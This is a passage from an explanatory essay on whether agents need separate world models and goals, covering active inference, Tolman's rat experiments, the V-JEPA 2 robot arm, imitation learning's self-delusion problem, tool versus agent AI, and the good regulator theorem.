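1. From its observations so far, the agent estimates the current state of the world.
2. For each plan, it uses its model to forecast what it would observe if it carried out the plan. The result is a set of probabilities, Q(observation | plan).
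3. It compares the forecast with a second set of probabilities, C(observation), which gives high values to the observations it prefers. The size of the mismatch is the plan's risk.
4. It adds the plan's ambiguity, which is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew what state the world was in. A plan that leads into thick fog has high ambiguity.
5. Plans with a lower total get a higher probability, and the agent acts on these probabilities.

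The formula for risk is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

risk = the sum, over all observations, of Q(observation | plan) × ln[Q(observation | plan) / C(observation)]

It is zero when the forecast matches the preferences exactly, and grows as they move apart.

The woman with the umbrella can be an active inference agent too. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) notes that a softmax transformation relates utilities to preferences of this kind. It raises the number e to the power of each utility and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. With her costs, C is about 88% for staying dry without an umbrella, 12% for staying dry with one, and 0.004% for getting wet. Ambiguity is zero, since she can always tell whether she is wet. The formula for risk then reduces to

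risk = expected cost − entropy of the forecast + 0.13

where the entropy is a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. If she carries the umbrella, the outcome is certain, and her risk is 2 − 0 + 0.13 = 2.13. If she leaves it, her risk is 3 − 0.61 + 0.13 = 2.52. Carrying has the lower risk, so the theory gives the same answer as expected utility. The two methods can come apart, though. If carrying the umbrella cost 2.5, expected utility would still favour carrying it, but the entropy term would tip the active inference agent towards leaving it at home.

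### When a prediction is a goal

Advocates often describe C as a belief. *The phantastic organ* says that expected free energy determines "the sort of creature we believe ourselves to be". On this description, the woman expects to stay dry because she is the kind of person who stays dry, and she picks up the umbrella to make her expectation come true. A natural reply is that a "prediction" is really a goal if it resists contrary evidence and the agent acts to make it true. When the world doesn't match it, the agent changes the world, just as the shopper changes the basket.

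That reply would be as empty as the theory that calls every motive a desire, unless a test could show that C behaves differently from an ordinary prediction. Junker and colleagues offer such a test. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red and dislikes seeing blue, but explores and finds only blue. Tables A and B, which describe the world, change to match, and the agent comes to expect blue wherever it goes. Table C stays the same, so the agent still prefers red. Because it can expect blue while preferring red, the agent has two separate kinds of state, which the Humean would call belief and desire.

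Swapping preferences gives the same result. Replacing the woman's C with one based on her neighbour's utilities, without changing her model of the weather, raises the risk of carrying the umbrella to 12 and makes the risk of leaving it 6.4, so she now leaves it at home.

The notation has helped to hide this, because researchers often use the letter P for both the agent's forecast of its observations and its preferences over them, as Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The forecast changes as observations come in, while the preferences usually stay constant during a run, so Champion and colleagues give them separate names, the forecast and the target. They also find that, under one derivation of the theory's standard formulas, only some preferences are compatible with the agent's model of its senses. For instance, if a faulty sensor reports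 "dry" at most 90% of the time even in perfect weather, the agent cannot have a target of seeing "dry" 99% of the time. This is an exception to the Humean idea that any desire can go with any belief, but it still leaves many possible targets for the same model.

In practice, researchers usually choose the goal themselves. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that these agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so someone has to specify their preferences in advance. They trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares between opposite corners, giving some only a final goal and others a separate goal for each step. None of the agents knew at first how their actions would move them. All ten agents with a precise goal for each step reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final goal were less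 reliable, with at least 60% succeeding in most episodes, but they discovered all six of the shortest routes. They also learned more about how the grid worked, because they had tried more of it.

The choice rule also mattered. Many of the agents with only a final goal did not rate any successful plan above the unsuccessful ones, so following the most probable plan could have led them the wrong way. Instead, for each possible next move, they added up the probabilities of all the plans in which that move came next. They then took the move with the highest total, which was usually a good one.

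Some cases are harder for the reply. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learned to prefer whatever they observed most often. An agent that kept running into obstacles learned to seek them out. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to Italy who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that they like spaghetti. Here C changes with the evidence, so a goal doesn't have to resist evidence. Resisting evidence also isn't enough to make something a goal. Sobel and Copp describe a man who is sure it won't rain even as black clouds approach, but who does nothing to keep the rain away. The visitor's taste for spaghetti and the woman's preference for staying dry both rank plans, which the man's stubborn belief does not. This ranking seems to be the part of the reply that still holds.

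Another difficulty is that an active inference agent can act without any preferences in C, so P seems to select actions without U. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, if one ignores preferences, expected free energy reduces to information gain, and the agent goes wherever it expects to learn most. The agent still has a goal, which is to find things out, but that goal is in the choice rule instead of in C, because the rule favours futures with informative observations.

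Curiosity does not follow automatically from a drive to predict well, either. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) took the quantity that active inference uses for perception and extended it into the future in the way they considered most natural. The resulting agent avoided gaining information. The standard formula encourages exploration because it adds a term that rewards information gain, so anyone who adopts it is choosing what the agent will pursue.

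It is hard to build an active inference agent that is indifferent to what it observes. Giving every observation the same value in C does not work, because risk is then lowest for plans with unpredictable results. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) instead treats having no preference over a variable as "liking whatever we predict will happen". The target then equals the forecast for every plan, so the variable's risk is always zero and gives the agent no reason to choose one plan over another.

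Advocates of active inference now disagree about whether the theory abolishes desires. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook, co-written by Friston, which says that the theory replaces the notion of value with that of prior belief. Four years later, *Active Inference*, a paper Friston also co-wrote that proposes criteria for agency in AI, holds that the theory "explicitly preserves" the distinction between beliefs and desires. The later position fits the mathematics better. Active inference shows that a goal can have the form of a probability distribution and sit in the same model as an agent's knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge could replace the goal.

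### Representations that describe and direct at once

The optimistic version of active inference is harder to divide into a model and a goal, because it has no separate table of preferences. The prediction that lifts an arm seems to be both a description of the arm and an instruction to move it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that many representations play both roles, and named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

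One of Millikan's examples is the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a pattern that varies with the direction and distance of the flowers. The dance both describes where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Those bees don't need to combine a belief about where the nectar is with a separate desire for it. A hen's food call works similarly on her chicks. People use such representations too. Someone who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" to a child at the table is describing a custom and telling the child to follow it. Millikan also suggests that a person's intention to do something both represents what they will do and guides them in doing it.

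Millikan regards these representations as more primitive than separate beliefs and desires. A creature that stores facts separately from goals needs a way to combine them before it can act, but bees following a dance do not. In terms of the decision formula, the dance and the bees' response amount to a policy that leads directly from a signal to an action. The hive might contain neither a list of probabilities nor a list of utilities, even though the bees reliably reach the flowers.

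This weakens the idea that every agent must have a world model and a goal as separate parts. It gives less support to the idea that a description can direct action by itself, because the dance depends on bees that evolved to respond to it by flying to the flowers. A biologist who films the dance can work out where the nectar is and stay in the laboratory, or use the location for a purpose the dance never serves, such as warning a farmer not to spray that field.

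## From watching the world to acting in it

Experimenters can let a system learn about its surroundings first and add a goal, or a means of acting, later. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known study of this kind, on rats, in 1930.

### Rats in a maze without food

Tolman and Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food in the goal box at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards.

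The rats that ate every day made steadily fewer wrong turns. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on the original data, the rats that never found food also improved over the 17 days, but only slightly. The third group did about as badly for ten days, and then its errors fell sharply. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single meal in the goal box, these rats did as well as the ones that had eaten there every day.

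The rats could hardly have learned every turn in the maze from one meal. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout while wandering unrewarded, but had not used what they knew until they had a reason to. He called this latent learning, and later described what the rats had acquired as a "cognitive map". Psychologists still cite the study for the distinction between learning (what an animal knows) and performance (what it does).

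Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* labels all the groups of rats as hungry. The third group therefore wanted food from the first day, rather than acquiring that goal after building a world model. On day 11 they learned that there was food in the goal box. In the expected-utility formula, the utility of food stayed the same and the probability of getting it by running to the box went up. The study therefore shows that an animal can leave knowledge unused until it bears on something the animal wants, but not that an animal could have the knowledge without wanting anything.

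Most psychologists of the time explained learning in terms of connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. In the usual version of this theory, rewards strengthen the connections, so rats that found no food should have learned very little.

Behaviourists replied that the unfed rats might have found something else rewarding, such as getting out of the maze at the end of each trial. This would explain their small improvement, but the third group had the same reward for ten days and improved greatly only after the food was introduced. A better reply uses the theory of Clark Hull and his follower Kenneth Spence. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that they explained behaviour with several quantities, including "habit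 strength, drive, incentive". Perhaps ten days of practice built up habits at each junction, and the food then gave the rats an incentive to use them.

If an explanation like Hull and Spence's is right, the rats had stored something closer to a policy than a world model. They would have known which way to turn at each junction, but not where the junctions were relative to each other. Even so, this explanation requires an incentive as well as a habit. Under both this explanation and Tolman's, what the rats had learned was not enough to send them to the goal box.

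Only a rat with a map of its surroundings, rather than a set of habits, should be able to work out a new shortcut when its familiar route is closed. Tolman and colleagues tested this in the 1940s by training 56 rats to reach food along a runway with several right-angled turns, then blocking it and offering other paths. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this experiment and later versions of it, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting. In the original experiment, the only light in the room came from a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have picked the right direction without a map by heading for the lamp.

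Rats may store something between a map and a habit. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* starts from the finding that how much rats benefit from exploring a maze before there is food in it depends on how they explored. A successor representation would explain this. For each place, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit every other place soon afterwards if it keeps moving as it has been. Like the traffic forecast in the first section, it averages over past behaviour, so its numbers mix the layout of the maze with the rat's habits. Tolman may not have meant anything as detailed as an internal picture of the maze. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that people misread Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps when they treat it as a rejection of behaviourism.

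### A robot arm that learned from video

Researchers can't find a rat's map by dissecting the rat, but engineers know what they put into a machine and in what order, so they can see more clearly what each part contributes. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that learned mostly by watching videos and then controlled a robot arm.

The first stage of training used a million still images and more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict what was missing. An encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, produced a compressed description of the visible parts, and a predictor estimated the description of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. This lets the model leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and capture things like the path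 of a moving object.

The trained model captured a lot about how people behave. With a small classifier trained on top of it, it could predict from video of someone cooking what they would do one second later. There were 3,568 possible answers, such as "wash sink", and the right one was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, compared with about 28% for the best earlier system. But the model had no input for an action, so it could not predict, for example, what would happen if a robot moved its hand ten centimetres to the left. It also had no way to compare the results of different actions.

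Assran and colleagues added actions in a second stage of training. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. Each recording includes the position and angle of the arm's gripper and how far open it is. They treated the change in these numbers from one frame to the next as the action. The predictor learned to estimate the encoder's description of the next frame from the earlier frames and the actions. They didn't tell it which task the operator was doing or whether the attempt had succeeded, and many attempts had failed.

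To make the arm do something, a person gives the system a photograph of the result they want, such as a cup in the gripper. The system then repeats a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into descriptions.
2. The planner proposes several hundred possible actions, at first more or less at random.
3. The predictor estimates the description of the scene that would follow each action.
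4. The planner scores each action by how far its predicted description is from the description of the goal.
5. It proposes new actions similar to the best ones, and repeats the prediction and scoring ten times.
6. The arm carries out the winning action, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

The planner can also compare sequences of several actions, in which case the arm carries out only the first before planning again. In symbols, the system chooses

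actions = the sequence that minimises | predicted description after the actions − description of the goal |

where the bars stand for the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers. With 800 proposals in each round, one action took 16 seconds to plan.

The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, using the same model in both and collecting no new data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned to imitate recorded robot movements directly. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million recordings, and the researchers trained it further on all of Droid. Each percentage for a single laboratory comes from ten attempts.

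| Task | V-JEPA 2, first lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The individual figures are rough because there were so few attempts. For example, the arm placed a box more often than it grasped one, even though it has to grasp a box before placing it. The overall advantage over Octo is too large to be luck, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the internet video.

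The parts of V-JEPA 2 are unusually easy to tell apart. The system learned to represent scenes from internet video and learned the effects of moving the arm from robot recordings. Its goal came only from the photograph. It turned predictions into movements by picking the action whose predicted result looked most like that photograph. If someone swaps the photograph of a cup in the gripper for one of an empty gripper above the table, the arm will move differently even though the system's knowledge hasn't changed.

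For tasks that involved placing an object, people also gave the system three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. By breaking the task up this way, people did a large part of the planning. Without the intermediate photographs, the system would have had to predict much further ahead, where its errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

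The model was also imprecise about the effects of its own actions. In one test, it rated a move of about five centimetres as best when the correct move was ten centimetres in the same direction. This error is less serious because the system takes a new image after every move and can correct itself. A worse problem was that the base of the arm was often out of view, so the model could not determine from the image which way was left for the robot. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

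Training on more video did not guarantee better control. Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator already trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained it further on Droid to predict the effects of actions and gave it the same kind of planner. Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of attempts but never picked up and placed an object. Because generating video is slow, it needed four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many proposals. The test therefore doesn't show that its knowledge was worse, since a planner also has to be able to use that knowledge in the time available.

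### A simulator for other agents

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the same idea to computers. It presents two language models that predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as the output of a typed command or the next screen of a phone app. The Qwen team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions. When the records came from AI agents, the team removed the agents' reasoning and kept only the actions and their results.

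The team then used the models in two ways, the first as a simulator in which a separate agent could practise. The team could specify situations that are rare in real life, such as a computer with so little disk space that an installation fails just after the download finishes. Agents trained with the simulator improved more than agents trained only in real environments. The simulator would predict the result of deleting every file as readily as the result of opening one, and the agent chose which to do.

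The other way was to take a model that had learned to predict environments and train it to be an agent. This gave better results on seven benchmarks than starting from a model without the prediction training. The knowledge and the policy are then in the same network, but the model still needed further training on tasks to become a good agent.

The last stage of training the simulator was reinforcement learning, but the reward was for accurate predictions. A model can learn from rewards without learning to change anything outside itself if it only has to match a recorded result to earn them.

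### The expert and the two boxes

V-JEPA 2 has a planner that compares actions. A system without a planner could instead do whatever its model predicts an expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can fail even when the model's predictions about the expert are perfect.

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who can see where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone records which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert saw beforehand. A model trained on these records will learn that the expert opens the left box half the time, and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

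Both of these are true. If the expert opens the left box, the model can work out where the prize is by Bayes' rule:

P(prize on left | expert opens left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens the left box when the prize is on the left and on the right. Now the model has to act in the expert's place, without seeing where the prize is. The expert opens each box half the time, so the model picks at random and happens to pick left. If it then treats its own pick as evidence, as it would the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is on the left. If it had picked right, it would have been just as certain that the prize was on the right. Its conclusion is correct half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

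The error comes from using an observation in place of an intervention. To observe a variable is to find out what value it happens to have, whereas to intervene is to set it from outside. The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. The model's choice has no such cause, since it would pick "left" half the time wherever the prize was. To repair the calculation, one replaces the expert's probabilities with the model's own. The usual notation for an intervention is "do":

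P(prize on left | do(open left)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The model now correctly predicts that it has an even chance of finding the prize.

It still has to guess where the prize is, and it will still be right half the time. The benefit comes when it can try again and learn from the results. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is careless, and plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At the start, a model that imitates the expert gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

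Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. Losing is evidence against machine 3, and should divide the odds in its favour by three, because the best machine loses 25% of the time and the others 75%. But if the model counts its own choice as if it were the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. Overall, the odds double. The model has just lost money on machine 3 and is now more confident that it is the best:

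| | At the start | After one loss on machine 3 | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice counted as evidence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Own choice treated as an intervention | 20% | 8% | 3% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each method. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and on a bad one in the other two. In one of the bad runs, it played machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on. Across the last five rounds of all three runs, it played the best machine 14 times out of 15. Some of that was luck, because the careless expert it was imitating would have played the best machine nine times on average.

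The repair requires knowledge that the records may not contain. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model would be right to be certain after its own pick. The records would look the same in that world, because the expert would still open a box each time and find the prize. The model could not work out which world it was in from any number of such records, so someone has to tell it or it has to experiment.

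One solution is to train the model with an expert present. The model makes its own choices, and at each step the expert shows what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's choice given the results of its own actions, so it never learns to read its own choices as clues to what the expert knows. This doesn't work with recordings, because as soon as the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem whenever the expert may have known something the recordings leave out.

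Hidden knowledge of this kind is common. The braking example in the first section assumed that the recorded collision rates gave the true effect of braking. But suppose many of the drivers who did not brake could see that the queue ahead was about to move. The records would then make not braking look safer than it would be for a taxi that couldn't see this. V-JEPA 2 probably has less trouble here, because the camera shows most of what the operator was reacting to, and where an arm goes depends much more on the command than on why the operator gave it. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the error to be small where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

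### Learning to experiment by watching

A system may be able to learn what actions do without acting itself, despite what the two-box problem might suggest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data can't reason about actions or experiments, whatever it is trained to optimise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a learner can passively receive data that isn't merely observational. For example, a scientific paper describes interventions and their results, which are still evidence about cause and effect for someone who only reads about them.

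Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert in a simple artificial world with five variables, A to E. In each episode, some variables affected others in a new pattern that the expert didn't know in advance. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the rest. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best variable to change. During training, the network only learned to predict the expert's actions and never took any itself.

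In every training episode, D had no effect on E. The researchers then let the network act in new episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the connection, and used it to score close to the best possible result. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest E so far or following correlations. Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked five of them as relevant. The network learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations that had never appeared in training.

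This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues. The expert with the boxes acts on information missing from the records, whereas the expert in Lampinen and colleagues' first experiment starts out ignorant and learns only from experiments that are in the records. When the network repeats those experiments, it gets the same kind of information the expert had, so it can choose on the same basis. The network did have to be able to intervene after training, since further tests showed that observing the variables at that point was not enough.

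Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object earned a reward. The player could make an object unique in one feature, pick it up, and see whether it earned the reward. The researchers gave the model four examples of good play, in which the secret feature was always one of the same two. The model could then find the right answer when the secret feature was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

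These results are easy to overstate because the worlds were tiny, with a handful of variables and few possible experiments, and the records showed an expert experimenting well. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. What the network learned also matters to the question of what knowledge adds to agency. It was imitating actions, and a cue indicated which variable to maximise. The records therefore gave it a policy for experimenting and pursuing goals, which a description of the world would not have given it.

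### Should the learner choose its own data?

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the strongest case that passive learners will fall behind agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against the proposal to build "tool" AIs, which only answer questions and leave all actions to humans. Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage, since users want things done and keeping a human in the loop is slow. More surprisingly, he argues that agents should also be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn from.

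Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, which makes it equivalent to a tool, and it will do better when some other action would help. Branwen adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless. Even then, the proof shows only that an agent could do at least as well. It doesn't establish how large the difference is or what it would take to achieve it.

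The argument about data is more informative. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With randomly chosen temperatures, it would need on the order of a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reducing the error to ε takes roughly 1/ε random tests, but only roughly log(1/ε) tests chosen this way. Not every problem allows such a large saving, but most data points in a big collection add little to what a good model can already predict.

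Choosing also matters where success is rare. Branwen imagines a collection of random robot arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grips. A learner that can try its best guess, see how it fails and try again will succeed much sooner. Records of experts have the opposite gap. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained on their records never sees what happens after one. Branwen's best example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in recorded human games, but became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions missing from those records.

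Branwen extends the argument to choices inside a network, such as which parts of an image to process and how long to spend on a hard question. These choices improve performance, but calling them "actions" stretches the meaning of the word. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph selects a computation to make its answer more accurate. That doesn't make it an agent under the working definition, which requires selecting outputs for their effect on the world.

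V-JEPA 2 supports one part of Branwen's argument and counts against another. The robot recordings were useful because human operators had chosen the movements, and 62 hours of random movement would probably not have worked as well. The choice of internet video mattered too. When the researchers used filtering software to select clips from one large video collection that resembled certain well-made datasets, average accuracy on six recognition tests was 1.4 points higher than with the unfiltered collection. But the model made none of these choices. A learner can benefit from data that someone else has chosen well, although the learner may know better what it still needs.

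The plan for the Scientist AI depends on this possibility. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments, ask questions and use tools, which seems to require an agent. They reply that these activities can take place outside the predictor. Scaffold code or people can decide which database to search or which simulation to run, using explicit rules that others can check. The predictor then uses the results as further information for its probabilities. If a learned component chooses the tools, developers should judge its choices by whether they make the predictions more accurate, regardless of how the predictions later affect the world.

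The proposal also uses the repair for the two-box problem. When the predictor estimates the effects of publishing one of its own forecasts, it treats the forecast as an intervention rather than as evidence about the facts that would normally lead to it.

The reply shows that choosing data need not make the predictor an agent, though a scaffold that looks for informative experiments still pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues also rule out the kind of practice that made AlphaGo superhuman if it would mean training the predictor on the results of its own actions in the world, because such training would not be consequence-invariant. New results can go into the dataset for a later version, but a learner that has to wait for its next version will improve more slowly than one that learns from each attempt. How much this delay would matter is unknown, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design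 of a complete agent with tools to future work.

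## What skilled action shows about stored knowledge

Tolman's rats seem to have known their maze for days before they had much use for the knowledge. The converse would be an animal or machine that acts well while knowing little about its surroundings. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and living things, published what they believed was a proof that this was impossible.

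### The good regulator theorem

Engineers who have to control something complicated, such as the air traffic around an airport, often begin by building a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that this step is necessary, and that the brain must also model its environment because it regulates its owner's chances of survival. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that Conant and Ashby's paper has been cited over 1,700 times, and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

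A small example shows what the theorem covers. Suppose a miller wants to control the water level in a pond fed by a river. The river may be high or low, and the miller has three options:

| | Open the sluice wide | Narrow the sluice | Drain the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| River high | Flooded | Normal | Empty |
| River low | Normal | Shallow | Empty |

Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, meaning the outcome varies as little as possible. A miller who narrows the sluice when the river is high and opens it wide when the river is low always gets a normal level, so the entropy is zero.

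The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always respond to the same state of the system with the same action. To see why, suppose the miller usually narrows the sluice when the river is high but sometimes opens it wide, so the pond is usually normal and sometimes flooded. Always narrowing the sluice would make the common outcome more common and the rare one rarer, which would lower the entropy, so this miller is not doing as well as possible. A regulator can always improve in this way if it varies between responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes. The most successful regulators can therefore vary their response to a state only between actions with the same outcome, and they would be simpler if they stuck to one of those actions.

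The miller's rule is therefore a function from states of the river to actions. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". Most people would call it a policy. The rule does not predict what the river will do tomorrow or what would happen if the miller broke it.

The definition of a model is so loose that even a constant action satisfies it. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so it carries no information about where the hole is. Engineers later proved a stricter result, the internal model principle, in which the controller must have a different state for every state of whatever is disturbing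 it. Thobani thinks this is still too loose, because it would count a bicycle's suspension spring as a model of the ground just because the spring's length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel.

Despite the word "every" in their paper's title, Conant and Ashby also do not prove that every good regulator is a model. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, even in their sense of the word, and dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex".

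Another problem is that low entropy need not be good. A miller who drains the pond every day also gets an entropy of zero, but cannot grind flour. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 essay by John Wentworth, makes the same point about a city where rubbish tends to pile up. A regulator that tried to clean the streets would sometimes fail, so it could make the outcome more predictable by doing nothing. Wentworth replies that one can make low entropy and high utility coincide by adding random coin flips to the outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes. But Wentworth concedes that the 1970 proof does not work with this change.

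### Two repairs

Wentworth's repair is to put a bottleneck between what the regulator observes and what it does. The regulator first receives data about a system and can keep only a summary of them. Later, a second input determines which task it faces, and it has to act on that input and the summary alone. A student who attends lectures and may bring notes to an exam is in this position. A summary of the argument that Wentworth accepted, after some corrections, has three steps, which for the student are:

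1. If the student is to do as well as possible, the notes must keep everything from the lectures that could affect the best answer to a question.
2. If any difference in the subject matter would change the best answer to some possible question, the notes must keep everything the lectures revealed about the subject.
3. If the notes also contain nothing unnecessary, they contain exactly what the lectures revealed about the subject, and leave out the lecturer's jokes.

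The summary has to preserve P(system | data), the probability of each state of the system given what the regulator observed. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a model than the miller's rule is. The summary has to preserve this much mainly because the exam is unpredictable. A student who knew the question in advance could memorise one answer and forget the rest of the subject.

The second step assumes a lot, because few real tasks depend on every detail of the world. A commenter who applied the argument to neural networks suggested a weaker version, in which a network stores whatever has affected its performance in training so far. Another later essay, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, drops a different assumption. Conant and Ashby had assumed that the system's state and the regulator's action fully determine the outcome, while the newer proof allows the outcome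 to depend partly on chance.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, preserve the claim that every good regulator has a model by redefining what it means to have a model. A toilet cistern with a float valve illustrates their approach. If the valve is open, the water rises at each step from empty to half full, or from half full to full. The valve closes when the float reaches the top. The cistern overflows only if the valve is open when the tank is already full.

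An observer can pick out a set of safe combinations: the valve open with the tank empty or half full, and the valve closed with the tank full. Each leads to another combination in the set, so a cistern that starts in the set never overflows. The observer can then use the set to attribute beliefs to the valve. When open, it "believes" the tank is empty or half full, and when closed, it "believes" the tank is full. These beliefs change as a person's would. Someone who knew the tank was at most half full, and then felt the float reach the top, would conclude that it was now full.

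Virgo and colleagues prove that a system can keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable set of states if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and never include an unacceptable state. The theorem also applies to an animal that regulates only its own body temperature, and the beliefs are still about its environment.

The drawback is that some of the models are trivial. Because a doorstop keeps a door open, an observer can say that it has a belief about the door, but the doorstop has only one state, so the belief never changes. A detective questions witnesses and rules out suspects, so the attributed beliefs change with every discovery and depend on what the detective does. Virgo and colleagues expect many interesting systems to fall between the two. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much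 as to the system, and that another observer could attribute different ones. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that an engineer must start by building a model.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought engineers would do better to leave models out. *General agents contain world models* traces this position to his 1991 article "Intelligence without Representation", where he proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at its surroundings at any moment does not need to store a description of them, which might be wrong or out of date. On this view, intelligent behaviour can emerge from repeated sensing and acting.

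Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. It had no central plan for what to do with a can. One routine drove the robot until it was facing something can-shaped. A separate routine monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when they stopped turning, without any message from the first routine. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore put a can in Herbert's hand, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

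Herbert is good evidence that a machine can complete a task with several stages without storing a map or predicting what its actions will do. But its task never changed, and its designers chose reflexes to suit what they knew about how cans look and what it usually means when the robot has stopped. Herbert could not have switched to collecting only the cans on the left-hand desks, or decided whether fetching a person would be quicker. The best argument that an agent needs a world model concerns agents that can handle new goals like these.

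### Recovering a model from choices

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that sufficiently general agents must have learned a model of their environment. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, where each action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

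In this environment, the agent receives a goal rather than rewards. The goal might be to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also specify actions. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple ones, and its length is called its depth. Goals can be joined by "or", so a maintenance robot might have to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

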